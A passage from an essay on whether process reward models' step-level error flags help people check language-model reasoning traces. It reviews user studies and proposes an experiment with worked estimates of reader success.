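I worry that wrong flags do more harm in reasoning traces than these results suggest, because the reader has no failing test to rerun. If a PRM flags a correct step and the reader changes it, the reader may never discover the mistake.

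### People who check a model's reasoning

Experiments with people who check reasoning traces are newer and fewer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, the September 2026 study whose planted errors had known positions, tested the layout of the reasoning. Each of its 50 participants looked for errors in one problem that a language model had solved in six formats. Some of the six traces contained an error and some were sound. Here are the results for four of the formats:

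| Format | Errors located | False alarms on sound traces | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then filled in | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Participants liked the plan format best, although they located far fewer errors in it than in plain reasoning. They most often chose the series of subproblems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, but they also raised the most false alarms in that format. The differences in false alarms are small in absolute terms, as the percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 sound traces for plain reasoning and 5 in 24 for subproblems. The differences in locating errors are larger, and they are a good reason not to judge a checking tool by how much its users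 like it.

The participants had no flags, so the study can't show whether flags help. But the traces averaged fewer than four steps, and in plain reasoning people found almost every planted error by themselves, so even a perfect PRM could hardly have improved their results there.

Being shown the location could help more when traces are longer. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonDiag, a system for traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. It marks suspect steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them. A mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace with a wrong final answer. She followed the red lines back from the answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

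Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two traces and then rated it on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. The paper concludes that the system works better than reading plain text, but no group read plain text for comparison, and the researchers did not measure how accurately users located errors.

This matters because the flags are often wrong. On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the detector caught 80% of the errors, but on average only 31% of its flags were correct. About 44% of the false alarms occurred because it wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it. Chen and colleagues chose to catch as many errors as possible and leave the user to dismiss the false alarms, which is sensible if users do dismiss them. High ratings aren't evidence that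 they do, since a user who believes a false alarm may be just as satisfied as one who recognizes it.

The interviews suggest that users had trouble recognizing errors here too. They quickly understood factual errors, for which the system showed evidence from the web. Logical errors took longer, and one user said that finding the root cause still needed a "fair amount of reasoning". The researchers conclude that locating a bad step is easier than explaining what is wrong with it.

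Neither study compared people who saw correct flags with people who saw wrong flags or none. Such a comparison seems hard to find for any kind of reasoning trace.

### The missing experiment

It would not be difficult to run. Readers would look at traces under five conditions, shown here for the pens problem:

| Condition | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| No flag | The five steps |
| Correct flag | Step 1 in red |
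| Flag at the exposure point | Step 3 in red |
| Wrong flag | Step 0 in red |
| Correct flag with a reason | Step 1 in red, with the note "check this multiplication" |

For each trace, the reader would name the first wrong step, or say that there is none, and then correct the solution. The researchers would record the time taken and the reader's confidence. Confidence is worth recording because it can predict accuracy poorly. In the eye-tracking study, programmers' confidence in a location had a correlation of only 0.32 with its accuracy.

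Comparing a correct flag with no flag would show whether perfect localization helps readers. If it doesn't, a better ProcessBench score won't help them either. The flag at the exposure point represents the PRM that reacts when the fraction of a pen appears. Readers shown this flag might trace the fraction back to the multiplication, or they might accept step 3 as the mistake and round the number differently.

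The exposure point depends on who is checking, so the researchers would need a separate group of readers to find it. They would uncover a trace one step at a time and stop as soon as something looked wrong. The step where most of them stopped would be the exposure point. In the pens trace, many people would stop at step 1, so a flag at the exposure point would be the same as the correct flag. The experiment therefore needs harder traces, in which most readers miss the error at first.

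A wrong flag should go on a sound step before the first error, because steps after the error often contain the wrong number and flagging one would give the reader a clue. Some traces should have no errors, and half of those should carry a false flag. Otherwise readers would learn that every trace contains a mistake and would never have to decide whether to believe the tool.

The reason should tell readers what to check without giving them the answer. "Check this multiplication" does this, but "5 × 12 is 60" reveals the answer, much as the explanations did in the web-programming experiment. The test could also include a wrong flag with a plausible reason. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on incorrect outputs, so adding a reason could make correct flags more useful but also lead people to trust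 wrong ones.

How much readers trust a flag will depend on how often the flags are right. Several of the professionals with ranked lists said they lost confidence in the tool when the first few statements were not faulty. Researchers could measure this effect directly by showing one group of readers flags that are right 80% of the time and another group flags that are right 40% of the time. They should also test having no tool separately from having a tool that reports no error, because a report of no error may reassure a reader who would otherwise have kept looking.

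The Georgia Tech tool seemed to help the best students most, but the researchers could identify these students only by their results. A short test of mathematical skill before the experiment would avoid that problem.

The experiment would need about 150 judgments per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of errors found. Five conditions would require 750 judgments, or 75 readers judging ten traces each. The actual number would be higher because answers from the same reader are not independent and readers would also have to judge error-free traces. The experiment would still be smaller than the study with 207 participants.

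The results would also make it possible to estimate how useful a particular PRM would be without testing each one on people. Suppose readers find the first error 60% of the time with no flag, 85% with a correct flag, 65% with a flag at the exposure point and 45% with a wrong flag. These rates are invented. The PRM's own record supplies the weights:

expected success = sum over conditions of (how often the PRM produces it × readers' success in it)

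For *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu's team counted how often the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM's flags on ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers were exact, early, late or missing. If we count early flags as wrong and late ones as exposure-point flags, readers with this PRM would succeed

0.632 × 85 + 0.250 × 45 + 0.073 × 65 + 0.045 × 60 ≈ 72% of the time

That is 12 points better than with no flag. On the harder Hard2Verify proofs, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM flagged the right step in 28% of flawed solutions, a different step in 50% and none in 22%. With the same invented rates for readers, the expected success rate is 59.5% if all the misplaced flags count as wrong ones, so showing the PRM's flags would be very slightly worse than showing none. If the misplaced flags all fell at exposure points, the rate would be 69.5%. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so we can't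 tell from them whether this PRM would help a reader.
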